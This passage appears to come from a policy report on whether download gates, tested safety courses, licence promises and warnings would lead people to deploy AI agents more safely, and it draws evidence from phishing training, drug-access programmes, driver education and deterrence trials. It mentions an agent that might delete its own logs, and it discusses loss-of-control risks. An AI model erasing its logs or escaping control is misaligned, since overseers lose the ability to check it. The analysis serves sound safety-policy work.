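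Published counts of exposed copies vary widely because scanners look for different things. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 copies exposed to the internet in late March, about 15,000 of which attackers could exploit directly. Some owners had exposed the program deliberately, and others had done so by mistake while installing it on rented servers or with packaging software.

These scans show that tens of thousands of copies were exposed despite a clear warning and a safe default, but they do not show that the acknowledgement failed. Some owners may never have seen it, because their copy was older than the warning or because a colleague or a script installed the program. The scans also miss everyone who followed the advice, because a scanner cannot detect a copy that accepts no outside connections. Forty thousand unsafe copies would be 2 percent of the total if two million people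 had installed OpenClaw, which might count as a success, but 40 percent if only 100,000 had.

Users' accounts suggest that many understood the danger. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed posts by OpenClaw users, including 2,425 that described outcomes in connection with limits on what the agent could access. The most common outcome was exposure to risk, described in about 30 percent of these posts, usually meaning that the agent had access to something rather than that it had done damage. One user was afraid to connect it to company data, and another ran it on a rented server to keep it away from personal files. People who write posts about security are probably more careful than average, so we cannot tell from these posts how common such precautions were.

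The same study found that users set the agent's access when they installed it, rather than during later tasks. It may therefore be better to warn people when they install an agent than when they download a model. But one user listed four settings that an operator had to add to make OpenClaw safe, so a person could read and believe the warning and still get one of them wrong.

### What a download gate could borrow

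Developers can easily make a download gate short and specific, and can include instructions on what users should do. If policymakers limit the gate to models that need it, it can also be rare and mostly accurate. The evidence on browsers and chatbots suggests that these features matter, and most of them require little beyond the developer's time.

Timing is a harder problem, because the warnings that changed behaviour came seconds or minutes before the decision they were meant to influence. A Chrome user who heeds a warning closes the page and is safe. Someone who downloads a model has usually already decided to use it, and the gate isn't meant to make every careful person turn back. It has to change what that person does later, perhaps when a manager asks why the agent keeps stopping for permission. None of the experiments above tested whether a warning still works after that kind of delay.

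In the Chrome results, the new text alone prevented about 2 percent of the cases in which people would have ignored the old warning, and the text and grey design together prevented about 40 percent. The earlier formula used 6 percent as the pessimistic estimate of users who would both learn the lesson and act on it, and 21 percent as the optimistic one. As a rough guide, the Chrome results suggest that even the pessimistic estimate may be too high for a gate that offers only text. The optimistic estimate looks possible only if the gate, like the redesign, makes the safe choice the easy one.

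A developer could make the main button on the model's page download a version packaged with a sandbox, restricted permissions and logs that the agent cannot change, and put the bare weights behind a link marked "Advanced". Many hurried users would probably take the first option without reading anything. Researchers who need the weights could still get them with one more click. But the software that runs a model usually controls what the model can reach, so the developer would need the makers of programs like OpenClaw to respect these settings. Users could also switch them off, as many OpenClaw owners seem to have done.

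A gate could also be the first in a series of warnings. Besides safety alerts, the host could email a reminder a few weeks later, when the user is more likely to be setting up an agent. Users would tune out these messages as well unless they were few and each contained something new.

An acknowledgement remains the weakest part of the design, because people can click it without reading the warning. A question that the user must answer correctly is harder to pass in 1.5 seconds.

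## Whether required instruction changes later conduct

Even a test that is hard to click through might not change how people act later. There seem to be no trials of safety courses for people who download AI models, but employers, drug regulators and governments have long required courses on other risks, and researchers have measured some of the results.

Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training and expressed the effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour by 1.02. The estimated effect on behaviour itself was 0.36, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero or large. A quiz at the end of a course measures knowledge, which is among the outcomes that training improved most in these studies.

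### Phishing training at work

Many companies send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, through eight months of these emails. The centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Four groups saw different training pages after clicking, and the control group saw only an error message.

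On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjusting for differences between emails, their odds of clicking were 9.5 percent lower. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but which email people received mattered much more. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a fake password notice, while almost 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy.

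One likely reason for the small effect is that few employees read the training. Depending on the version, between 37 and 51 percent of sessions ended immediately, and only 24 percent of them were completed. Requiring users to finish the course before they get the model would solve this problem, at least formally.

Some evidence suggests that finishing an interactive lesson helps. Employees who completed one, which included questions about an example email, had 19 percent lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who were shown one but didn't complete it. For static pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5 percent higher odds. Neither comparison was randomized. People who voluntarily finish a lesson may already be more careful, and only people who keep clicking get several sessions. Ho and colleagues doubt that such differences fully explain the results,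 since completing a static page brought no benefit. But an interactive lesson takes more effort to finish, so the people who finish one may be more conscientious than those who finish a static page.

The centre's annual security course is a better guide to the effects of compulsory instruction, because all employees had to take it. The course included videos and quizzes. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed it and how often they clicked on phishing links. Those who had finished it more than a year earlier did about as badly as those who had finished within the past month. But the study had no untrained group, and the results would look the same if employees had remembered the lessons permanently. In earlier research, though, people's scores on security quizzes returned to their old level within four or five months.

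The other large trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), had a worse result. Over 15 months, 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight fake emails. A random half saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering their password. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, about 27 percent more than the 2,155 in the other half.

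Training may have made people feel too safe. Of the survey respondents who remembered the training page, 43 percent said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40 percent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This explanation is tentative because only 151 people completed the survey. The page was also optional, unlike a tested course. Still, the survey gives some support to the earlier worry that passing a test could make users feel safer than they are.

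The same trial tested warnings at the top of the emails. Employees who saw no warning took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for those who saw a short warning and 893 for those who saw a detailed one. These results somewhat overstate the benefit of warnings, because the warnings appeared only on the fake phishing emails and so were always right. Still, a sentence shown at the moment of decision cut dangerous actions by two-thirds, while a professionally designed lesson did not reduce them.

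A later experiment from the same university, ETH Zurich, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), separated the effect of the lesson from the effect of the reminder that comes with it. The researchers sent three fake emails to 4,554 employees over six weeks. After a first failure, one group saw the usual training page. Another got only an email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group never learned that they had failed. The table covers people who failed at least once and had a later chance to improve.

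| What happened after a failure | People | Clicked in all three emails | Entered login details all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 15.0% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 12.6% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 6.6% | 1.5% |

The last column represents only about 10, 1 and 2 people, so its difference between the training page and the warning email means little. The email did about as well as the page, and better on clicks, without teaching anyone how to recognise phishing. Lain and colleagues conclude that training works mainly as a reminder, and that even the employees who fail most often do so from inattention rather than lack of knowledge. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice brought no significant improvement.

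A first safety course for people who download AI models may have more to teach than this phishing training did. Office workers have heard about phishing for years, and this company already gave them yearly refreshers. Many people who download a model have probably never been told that an agent might delete its own logs. But if carelessness with AI agents is also mostly a matter of attention, a course may do little to reduce it.

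The instructions given in training also seem to matter. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 campaigns involving 19,341 university employees. They estimate that clicking on a fake email and then seeing a training page made an employee between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next one. Pages that explicitly encouraged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this increase, while pages with an annotated copy of the email slightly enlarged it. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the study can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the click. The finding on reporting fits the advice from product-warning research to give people an instruction.

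Some results are much more positive. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that susceptibility fell 52 percent within six to eight months of regular fake emails with immediate feedback. But click rates also depend on which email is sent. At UC San Diego Health, the most effective email drew about 17 times as many clicks as the least effective. A fall over time is therefore hard to interpret unless an untrained group gets the same emails.

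### Courses that stand between patients and drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets stricter conditions on access to some dangerous drugs than anyone has proposed for AI models. It requires manufacturers to set up a programme that prescribers, pharmacies or patients must go through before anyone can get the drug.

One of these programmes covers fast-acting fentanyl, which patients take as a spray, lozenge or tablet that dissolves in the mouth. The FDA approved it only for sudden cancer pain in people whose bodies are already used to opioids, because any dose could stop the breathing of someone who isn't used to them. Since 2012, prescribers and pharmacists have had to complete training, and patients have had to sign a statement that they understand the risks.

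*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, by Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, draws on 4,877 pages of FDA documents obtained through a freedom of information request. A year after the programme began, 87.4 percent of surveyed prescribers knew that patients without opioid tolerance must not be given these drugs, and after five years 91.8 percent did. Yet an analysis of insurance claims in the fourth year found that 12,916 of the 25,322 patients who received them, or 51 percent, were not tolerant. A year later the figure was between 34.6 and 55.4 percent, depending on the product.

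Limitations in the data may explain some of this gap. Each survey covered only about 300 prescribers, who received $125 for answering and may have been better informed than their colleagues. The FDA also asked the manufacturers to check their method of identifying tolerant patients. But many prescribers reported departing from the training. In the fourth year, 34 percent said they prescribed the drugs for long-term pain not caused by cancer.

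The programme had a plan for removing prescribers who broke the rules, but the documents contain no report of anyone being removed. The FDA also weakened one of the forms. Prescribers originally had to declare, "My patient is opioid tolerant". After manufacturers and doctors complained that the rules restricted clinical judgement, the FDA changed this to a statement that the prescriber understood which patients count as tolerant. In its five-year evaluation, the FDA concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal.

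A more favourable study, *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019), examined 99,601 prescriptions for these drugs from 2010 to 2014 under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Before the programme, about 30 percent of first prescriptions went to patients with no known tolerance. This share fell by about a fifth when the programme started and then kept falling.

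The two sets of figures are hard to compare. Fleischman and colleagues looked only at first prescriptions, and counted patients as tolerant if they had received enough opioids on average over any of several periods of up to 90 days. The manufacturers required seven continuous days of opioids immediately beforehand, a standard fewer patients would meet. The programme quite possibly made prescribing safer but still left it very unsafe. Fleischman and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors outside the programme, so something else may have caused part of the improvement.

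They also found that total prescribing fell by 26.7 percent at the start, then climbed back to near its old level. The recovery coincided with the rise of Subsys, a fentanyl spray whose manufacturer reportedly helped prescribers and patients through the programme's requirements. An AI developer that wants many downloads would have a similar incentive to make its safety course easy to get through. The initial fall was about 27 percent for patients with and without a cancer diagnosis, so the requirements deterred approved uses about as much as unapproved ones.

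iPLEDGE, the programme for the acne drug isotretinoin, asks much more of people. The drug can cause severe birth defects. According to *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?*, a woman needed two negative pregnancy tests before her first prescription under the original rules. Every month she then took another test, received more counselling, and told the system which two forms of contraception she was using. Her answer had to match her doctor's. This checks what people do as well as what they know, and it happens each time they want more of the drug.

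The evidence on iPLEDGE is mixed. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* counts more than 4,600 reported pregnancies between 2006 and 2017, and cites data suggesting that iPLEDGE did not significantly reduce fetal exposure compared with SMART, the less strict programme before it. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* describes a study of 9,912 courses of treatment at the health provider Kaiser Permanente in California, with 29 exposed pregnancies, which found that the risk of fetal exposure was significantly lower under iPLEDGE.

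Comparisons between countries don't settle whether required instruction changes later conduct. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age* gives ranges of 3.3 to 6.5 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users in the United States, 3.1 to 6.2 in Canada and 3.5 to 6.7 in Germany. The American and Canadian ranges are similar even though Canada's programme is voluntary, as *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* notes, which might suggest that compulsory monthly checks don't make a big difference. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the American figures rely on reports sent to the FDA, which may miss many pregnancies, and include several years before iPLEDGE existed.

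A regulator can also decide that such a requirement is no longer worth keeping. In 2025, the FDA ended its programme for clozapine, an antipsychotic drug with similarly strict controls.

### Driver education

Many randomised trials have tested courses for drivers, and the outcome that matters, crashes, is easy to define. *Effects of interventions for preventing road traffic crashes* summarises a review of 24 trials, which found that courses for people who already had a licence did not reduce crashes. A review of three trials of school courses for teenagers also found no reduction in crashes, and it found an increase in injuries due to teenage driving. The usual explanation is that the courses led some teenagers to get their licences sooner, so they spent more time driving at the most dangerous age. Both reviews are about twenty years old and cover only rich countries.

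According to *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?*, a review of eight studies found that retraining moderately improved older drivers' awareness and driving behaviour but did not reduce crashes, the same gap between learning and results seen in cybersecurity trainees. Crashes are rare, so small studies could easily miss a modest benefit.

Driver education can lead teenagers to start driving earlier, and AI education raises a similar concern. A firm that has hesitated to give an agent access to its systems might treat a certificate as permission to go ahead. But an education requirement also deters some people, so it could increase or reduce use overall.

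A different approach has worked better for young drivers. Under graduated licensing, learners first drive with a supervising adult, then alone except in the riskiest conditions, such as at night or with young passengers. *Interventions to Prevent Unintentional Injuries Among Adolescents* combined five studies and found 19 percent fewer road accidents, with a confidence interval from 12 to 25 percent. Only two of the studies were randomised, and the review rates the evidence as low quality. Graduated licensing gives learners practice while limiting the damage they can do, so it doesn't depend on their remembering a lesson.

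It is hard to say what compulsory driver training adds to graduated licensing restrictions. *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022), a study of 136,643 young people, found that applicants aged 16 and 17, who had to take training and follow graduated licensing rules, did better on licence examinations than applicants aged 18 to 24, who did not have to do either. The groups also differed in age and in the other rules they faced, so the training may not be the reason.

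*A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training* describes a planned trial in Pennsylvania that should give a clearer answer. Researchers will randomly assign 999 learners to professional lessons behind the wheel, online training in spotting hazards, or an online course on other topics, then follow them for six months after they get their licences. The comparison between real practice and online teaching would also be useful for AI education, because a download gate can offer online teaching much more easily than practice.

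### Research-ethics training

People who take research-ethics courses are more like those who download models, and PhysioNet requires such a course before it releases hospital data. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009) combined evaluations of 26 programmes and found a modest overall benefit. *How Do We Know What Works?*, by Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues, reports that more recent meta-analyses also found a positive effect, but that it varied considerably between programmes.

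These results provide little evidence about misconduct itself. Researchers who fabricate data try to hide it, and few are caught, so misconduct is much harder to measure than what students know or how they judge an invented case. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* quotes Michael Kalichman, a specialist in the field, as saying that we don't know whether this education works. It adds that courses differ so much in their aims and methods that their evaluations often can't be compared.

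Some evidence also suggests that instruction can do harm. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* found no support for its main hypothesis, and the intervention seemed to encourage people to rationalise these practices. The paper cites earlier work in which training made people overconfident about handling ethical problems, and suggests that reforming research institutions may do more good than trying to improve individuals.

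The weak results may be partly due to poor courses. *America COMPETES at 5 years* examined the training plans of research-intensive American universities and found that 86 percent gave the training only once, despite official guidance to repeat it at each career stage. A course that people take only once, before downloading a model, would have the same flaw.

### What a download allows

The more successful measures in these fields gave people practice, feedback, repeated reminders or a check at the point of use. A download gate can provide some of these more easily than others.

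Feedback is easy. The specimen gate already explains why an answer is wrong and lets the user correct it.

A host could also have users practice, though this takes longer. It could run a simulated agent in the browser, let the user choose its permissions, and then show what the agent does with them. This would be closer to the real task than a multiple-choice question, but people may not finish it. At UC San Diego Health, employees completed 32.6 percent of sessions with the standard static page and only 15.6 percent with the standard interactive lesson. Those employees could close the page without consequence, whereas people who gave up on a gate would have to go without the model or look for an ungated copy.

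Repeating the instruction is difficult when it is tied to a download, because the user may never return to the host. The ETH Zurich results suggest that emailed reminders might help as much as the course itself, but the host doesn't know when a user is about to deploy an agent, so it can't time the reminders to arrive then.

The host cannot check anything when a model is used. A pharmacist can withhold next month's isotretinoin until the patient takes another test, but someone who has a model's weights never has to come back to the host. Only the software that runs the agent, or a cloud company that rents out the machines, could require another check before the agent gets administrator access.

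Graduated access has the same problem. A developer could let new users try a model online for a month with limited permissions, then give them the weights. Users would get some supervised practice, but the restrictions would end once they downloaded the weights, and experienced researchers would have to wait too.

The phishing trials provide a rough check on the earlier formula, which estimated that 6 to 21 percent of users would both learn a lesson and act on it. The 9.5 percent reduction at UC San Diego Health is near the bottom of that range, and the 19 percent associated with completing an interactive lesson is near the top. The annual course, which most resembles a gate, showed no measurable benefit. Phishing is an imperfect guide because its victims are often distracted rather than ignorant, but these results suggest that the optimistic figure of 21 percent would be hard to reach.

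### The missing experiment

A host such as Hugging Face could test a gate directly. It would choose a popular new model that can act as an agent and require everyone to log in before downloading it. It would then randomly assign each account to one of three groups:

- no gate, so that the download starts at once
- a notice with the risk statements
- a short tested course like the specimen gate

Colleagues share files and advice, so the host should put everyone with the same company email domain in the same group.

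After a month, the host would email all three groups a question about a decision, such as how much access to give an agent that shuts down cloud machines, to test whether people remembered the lesson. The host would also look for public projects that use the model and check whether they run an agent with administrator rights, outside a sandbox or without logs. The host should hide each project's group from the people or scripts that check it.

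The second measure needs a large sample. Suppose that 5 percent of projects in the no-gate group have unsafe settings, and that the host wants to be able to detect a fall to 4 percent. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real, and a 5 percent significance level, meaning a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. These choices give the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

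n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(0.05 × 0.95) + (0.04 × 0.96)] ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

The host would therefore need about 6,700 users in each group, or roughly 20,000 in total. The number depends heavily on how well the course works:

| Fall in unsafe settings | Similar in size to | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 3% | Chrome's redesigned warning | 1,500 |
| 5% to 4% | Completing an interactive phishing lesson | 6,700 |
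| 5% to about 4.5% | Average phishing training at UC San Diego Health | 31,600 |

If the host compares all three groups with one another, it has three chances of a false positive. Ho and colleagues planned for this by dividing the significance level by three. Doing the same here would raise the middle figure to about 9,000.

These figures are for users whose settings the host can see. If only one downloader in ten publishes a project, the middle figure becomes 67,000 downloaders per group. A very popular model might still attract enough people, and several hosts or developers could pool their results.

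If careless users abandon the course and only careful ones finish, the course group will look safer even if nobody learned anything. The host should therefore count everyone in the group it first assigned them to, and try to find the projects of people who left and got the model elsewhere. It should also report how many people left, because losing users is a drawback of requiring the course. The emailed question has a similar weakness, since the people who reply may be the ones who paid attention.

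Public projects also differ from the private company systems where an agent might do the most damage, and even a very large trial would be unlikely to observe a loss of control. But unsafe settings are a reasonable substitute measure, and the trial would cost little compared with a law that applied to every download. If the course improved recall but left the settings unchanged, as the fentanyl programme's results suggest it might, policymakers would do better to work on safer default settings than on a longer course.

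## Whether declarations and warnings restrain people who would break the rules

Someone who intends harm, or who knows the rules and finds them inconvenient, needs a reason beyond a safety course to hold back. A gate could provide one by including a promise or a warning of consequences. Developers already ask for promises in their licences, but these have achieved little so far. Criminologists have tested warnings on people who were about to do something illegal or close to it, and some worked surprisingly well.

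### What a licence promise does

Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, argued for licences that let people have a model only if they agree not to use it in certain ways. Such a licence states who owns the rights, who receives permission, what the permission covers and what restrictions apply. Users who click to accept one before getting access are declaring that they will follow those restrictions.

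The restrictions can draw on what the developer knows about the model. One of the paper's examples is an image-captioning program that performs badly in low light and always gives an answer, even for objects that were not in its training data. Contractor and colleagues therefore drafted a clause that forbids using it to identify things for people with impaired vision. A developer could similarly write a clause about loss of control, such as one forbidding users to give an agent administrator access without logs that the agent cannot change. Anyone who read the clause would also learn something about the risk.

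A vague promise is much less useful than a specific one. The licence for JSON, a common data format, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil". As Contractor and colleagues point out, most users can probably convince themselves that they are not doing evil. A promise to "deploy agents responsibly" would have the same problem.

Restrictions also have to be passed on with the model. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who distributes a model, or one derived from it, to give every recipient a copy of the agreement, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025).

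A developer can act on a broken promise only if it finds out about it. Contractor and colleagues suggest requiring audits or regular reports where violations are hard to detect. The developer can then ask the user to fix the problem, cut off access, or sue for breach of contract or infringement of its intellectual property. It can cut off access to a cloud service but not to downloaded weights, so if someone who has the weights refuses to fix the problem, the developer's remaining option is to sue.

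In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) doubt that these lawsuits would succeed. Copyright may not protect model weights, which a court could regard as purely functional, and without copyright there may be nothing to license. A contract claim might survive, but some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright law does not protect. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so someone who gets the weights from a colleague may not be bound.

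Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sought damages or a court order to enforce its use terms, although some had suspended accounts. The licences of popular image generators would forbid making sexual images of people without their consent, but many users made them anyway. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the owners of websites that used open models to make such images.

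A gate would strengthen the contract claim by recording who agreed, but it would do nothing about the doubts over copyright.

Contractor and colleagues suggest that a company may also obey a restriction to avoid expensive litigation, since companies have lawyers who review software licences. This seems to be the most promising use of an attestation. A firm that cuts corners to meet a deadline has money and a reputation to lose, and its lawyers might stop an engineer who would have ignored a warning. How well this works depends on whether the lawyers think anyone could enforce the terms, and Henderson and Lemley give them good reasons to doubt it.

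### How often the restrictions survive

Licences with use restrictions spread quickly. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) examined the 174,163 model pages on Hugging Face that had a licence in January 2024. About 24 percent used a Responsible AI License (RAIL), up from 1 percent in September 2022. Only the permissive Apache licence was more common. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, however, so the growth was greater among less popular models.

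These figures probably overstate how many developers thought about misuse. RAIL licences were most common on text-to-image models, after the developers of Stable Diffusion chose one, and many people who adapted that model may have just kept its licence. McDuff and colleagues interviewed four developers who did choose deliberately. One spoke of a need for people to think about how to use models responsibly, so for that developer the licence was partly a form of education.

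Licence restrictions often disappear once someone builds a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched public Python code for about 9,000 popular models and compared each model's licence with that of the project using it. The licences conflicted in 35.5 percent of 362,424 links between models and projects, mostly because the model had an AI-specific licence and the project had a permissive one. Only 0.4 percent of the links that began with an AI-specific licence ended in a project that also had one.

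The 35.5 percent figure depends heavily on what counts as a conflict. Jewitt and colleagues applied two older sets of compatibility rules to the same links and found conflicts in 1.1 and 3.2 percent. They prefer their own rules because the older ones were not written for AI licences and miss use restrictions. But their method may count some projects that did nothing wrong. Code that names a model often fetches the weights from Hugging Face when it runs, so the developer may never have redistributed the model and may be free to choose any licence for the code.

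Even if many of these projects are legal, someone who reads only the application's licence will not learn that the model has restrictions. A gate would partly solve this, because anyone whose copy of the application downloads a gated model must get access to the model themselves. It would not help when the application's owner runs the model on a server for users.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found a similar drift among models, as people chose more permissive licences when they adapted one another's work. The paper suggests that pressure towards openness matters more to developers than the prospect of legal enforcement. Few developers have gone to court, so that would be a reasonable judgement.

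### A Llama model for the Chinese military

In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that six Chinese researchers had built ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence, from one of Meta's Llama models. Two of their three institutions were under the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. Meta's terms prohibited military use and espionage, and Meta told the reporters that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised.

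The researchers may never have agreed to those terms. Pomfret and Pang identify the model as Llama 2 but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Meta offered that earlier model for research and non-commercial use, and its weights soon leaked. If the researchers used a leaked copy, they may not have had to click to accept any terms.

The tool may not have been very good. The researchers adapted the model with only 100,000 military dialogue records, which a Meta vice president called "a drop in the ocean". But they said the tool outperformed some other models, and *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes further Chinese research that used Llama for radar jamming and combat simulations.

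The researchers described what they had done in a published paper, so detection was not the obstacle to enforcement. They evidently did not expect that Meta could do anything about it, and Meta had few options against a foreign army. Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". An attestation about loss of control would be just as weak against a military laboratory, which would probably know the risks already.

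Within days of the report, Meta was promoting Llama for American national security (Fortune, 2024). A developer can waive its own restrictions for users it favours. Policymakers who want a rule against some dangerous use to apply to everyone would have to write it into law.

### The encryption declarations of the 1990s

The United States has required people to acknowledge a legal notice before downloading software. In the 1990s it restricted exports of strong encryption, but these restrictions were hard to apply to programs distributed over the internet. MIT asked people downloading PGP, a program for encrypting email, to confirm first that they were eligible to have it and would not export it. Netscape asked for a similar declaration before people could download the version of its web browser with strong encryption.

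In December 1996 the government wrote this practice into the Export Administration Regulations. Putting strong encryption software on the internet would count as exporting it unless the site checked that the computer requesting the file had an address in the United States or Canada, told users that export controls applied, and required every user to acknowledge that they understood this.

Copies of both programs appeared on foreign websites anyway, because only one person had to break the promise. The government relaxed most of the restrictions in 2000.

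The declarations failed to keep the software in North America, but they let distributors offer it legally. An AI developer might value a similar requirement for the same reason, regardless of its effect on safety. The comparison is somewhat unfair to safety education, though. A safety notice does some good if it makes one engineer more careful, even if a thousand other people lie to get past it, whereas an export control fails when a single copy gets out.

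### Warnings on decoy websites

The best evidence that a warning can restrain people comes from Australian research on preventing people from viewing child sexual abuse material. The researchers built a real fitness website for young men and placed fake adverts on it. In two of the trials, the adverts were for "barely legal" pornography, which stood in for illegal material for legal and ethical reasons. Visitors did not know they were in an experiment. The software randomly sent those who clicked either straight to the fake site's entrance page or to a full-screen warning first.

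Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021) reported the first results in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*. In *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022) then tested warning messages on a site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded a sexual picture of a woman. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2024) tested new messages on the same kind of site as the first study in *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users*.

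| Trial | People | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 419 | 73% | 48% to 62%, depending on the message |
| 2022 | 528 | 60% | 38% to 43% |
| 2024 | 474 | About 75% | 35% to 47% |

In the first trial, the two most effective messages said that the police could trace users' internet addresses and that the material might be illegal. Messages about harm to viewers or to the women in the pictures were less effective. This is discouraging for a gate that only describes risks, because most of its text would resemble the messages about harm.

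But in the 2024 trial, messages encouraging people to seek help also worked, so a threat is not always necessary. Pictures and animation added little or nothing in the later trials.

In the 2022 figures, 61 of the 96 people (64 percent) who reached the entrance page in the group without a warning clicked to enter. Of the 98 who had continued past the text warning, 76 (78 percent) did so. The warning seems to have turned away mostly the curious and the undecided, leaving a smaller and more determined group.

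CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department service that reviews crime programmes, rates these warnings "Effective". But the trials measured only whether people tried to enter one site, so they could not show whether those who turned back went to another.

*Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending* reports on interviews with convicted or arrested offenders, in which the few who had seen warnings online said they carried on regardless. This is consistent with the trials, because people who heeded a warning and stopped would be much less likely to end up in such a study. But it suggests that warnings have little effect on the people who go on to offend.

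### Warning banners on attacked computers

In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) tested warnings on people who had already broken the law. They set up computers for hackers to break into, and only some of the computers displayed a warning once an intruder was inside.

Across two experiments with 588 computers and 4,826 intrusions, a warning banner shortened intruders' visits but did not make them leave immediately or return less often. In the second experiment, it shortened repeat visits less on computers with a fast internet connection, perhaps because those were more useful to the intruders.

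Later studies had mixed results. *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Wilson, Maimon and colleagues, 2015) found that a surveillance message made intruders less likely to type commands during longer first visits, and described this as modest support for deterrence. *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) found that a warning restrained intruders with limited privileges but not those with administrator access, who could do the most damage. CrimeSolutions rates such banners "Ineffective".

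A warning can also lead rule-breakers to hide. *Evidence Based Cyber Security*, Maimon's slides on these experiments, reports that intruders tried to cover their tracks on 57 percent of computers with no sign of surveillance and on 78 percent of those with both a surveillance banner and visible monitoring software. Another comparison in the slides found that the banner made no significant difference. Still, a developer that threatens to trace misuse should expect some people to register with a throwaway account or use an ungated copy, and those people would then miss its safety alerts.

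The most striking result in the slides concerned who appeared to be logged in, rather than any warning text. Computers averaged 18.5 intrusions when nobody else seemed to be logged in and 4.3 when an administrator did. The apparent presence of an ordinary user did not lower the average. Intruders apparently cared more about whether someone who could stop them was there than about what a banner said.

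Most of these attacks were unsophisticated. Maimon told START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, that the findings would not apply to government and financial networks, which attract more skilled hackers.

### Adverts against paid attacks

The British police tried warning people even earlier, while they were searching for illegal "booter" services. For a few tens of dollars a month, these services carry out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Some of their customers are gamers who want to knock opponents offline.

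According to Professional Security, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts from late December 2017 to June 2018 aimed at young men in the UK who searched for booters, which are services that carry out denial-of-service attacks for a fee. The adverts told them that the attacks were illegal. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues studied the effects of several police interventions and concluded that this campaign led to a lasting reduction in attacks.

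The study was not a randomised trial, and police were acting against booters in other ways during the same period, so the adverts may not explain all of the fall in attacks. But it has an advantage over the research with decoy websites because it counted actual attacks, which would not have fallen if people had simply moved from one booter to another.

The NCA also gave people a reason to take its warnings seriously. It later revealed that it had set up fake booter sites and collected the details of people who registered, according to The Record's *UK National Crime Agency reveals it ran fake DDoS-for-hire sites*. In December 2024 it ran new search adverts alongside an international operation against booter services.

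Researchers who study this market do not expect to eliminate it. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025) argues that it would be a win if booters stopped being casual tools for teenagers and became niche services for committed criminals. That goal is sensible when each attack does limited damage, but it is much less reassuring for loss of control, which one committed person might be enough to cause.

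A model host could copy the timing of these adverts by showing a message to anyone who searches for a model with its refusals removed. The message would have to be honest about the law, so it could warn about particular crimes but not about downloading such a model, which is generally legal.

### Honesty oaths and self-declared age

An attestation is a promise rather than a threat, and there is some evidence that promises affect behaviour too. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld and colleagues, 2024), 21,506 people in Britain and the United States played a game in which they could earn more by evading tax. Most first made one of 21 declarations of honesty, and the rest made none.

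Ten of the declarations significantly improved compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved tax evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect. Experts proposed and selected the wordings but failed to predict which would work best. A developer that writes an attestation without testing it therefore has a fair chance of choosing one that has little or no effect.

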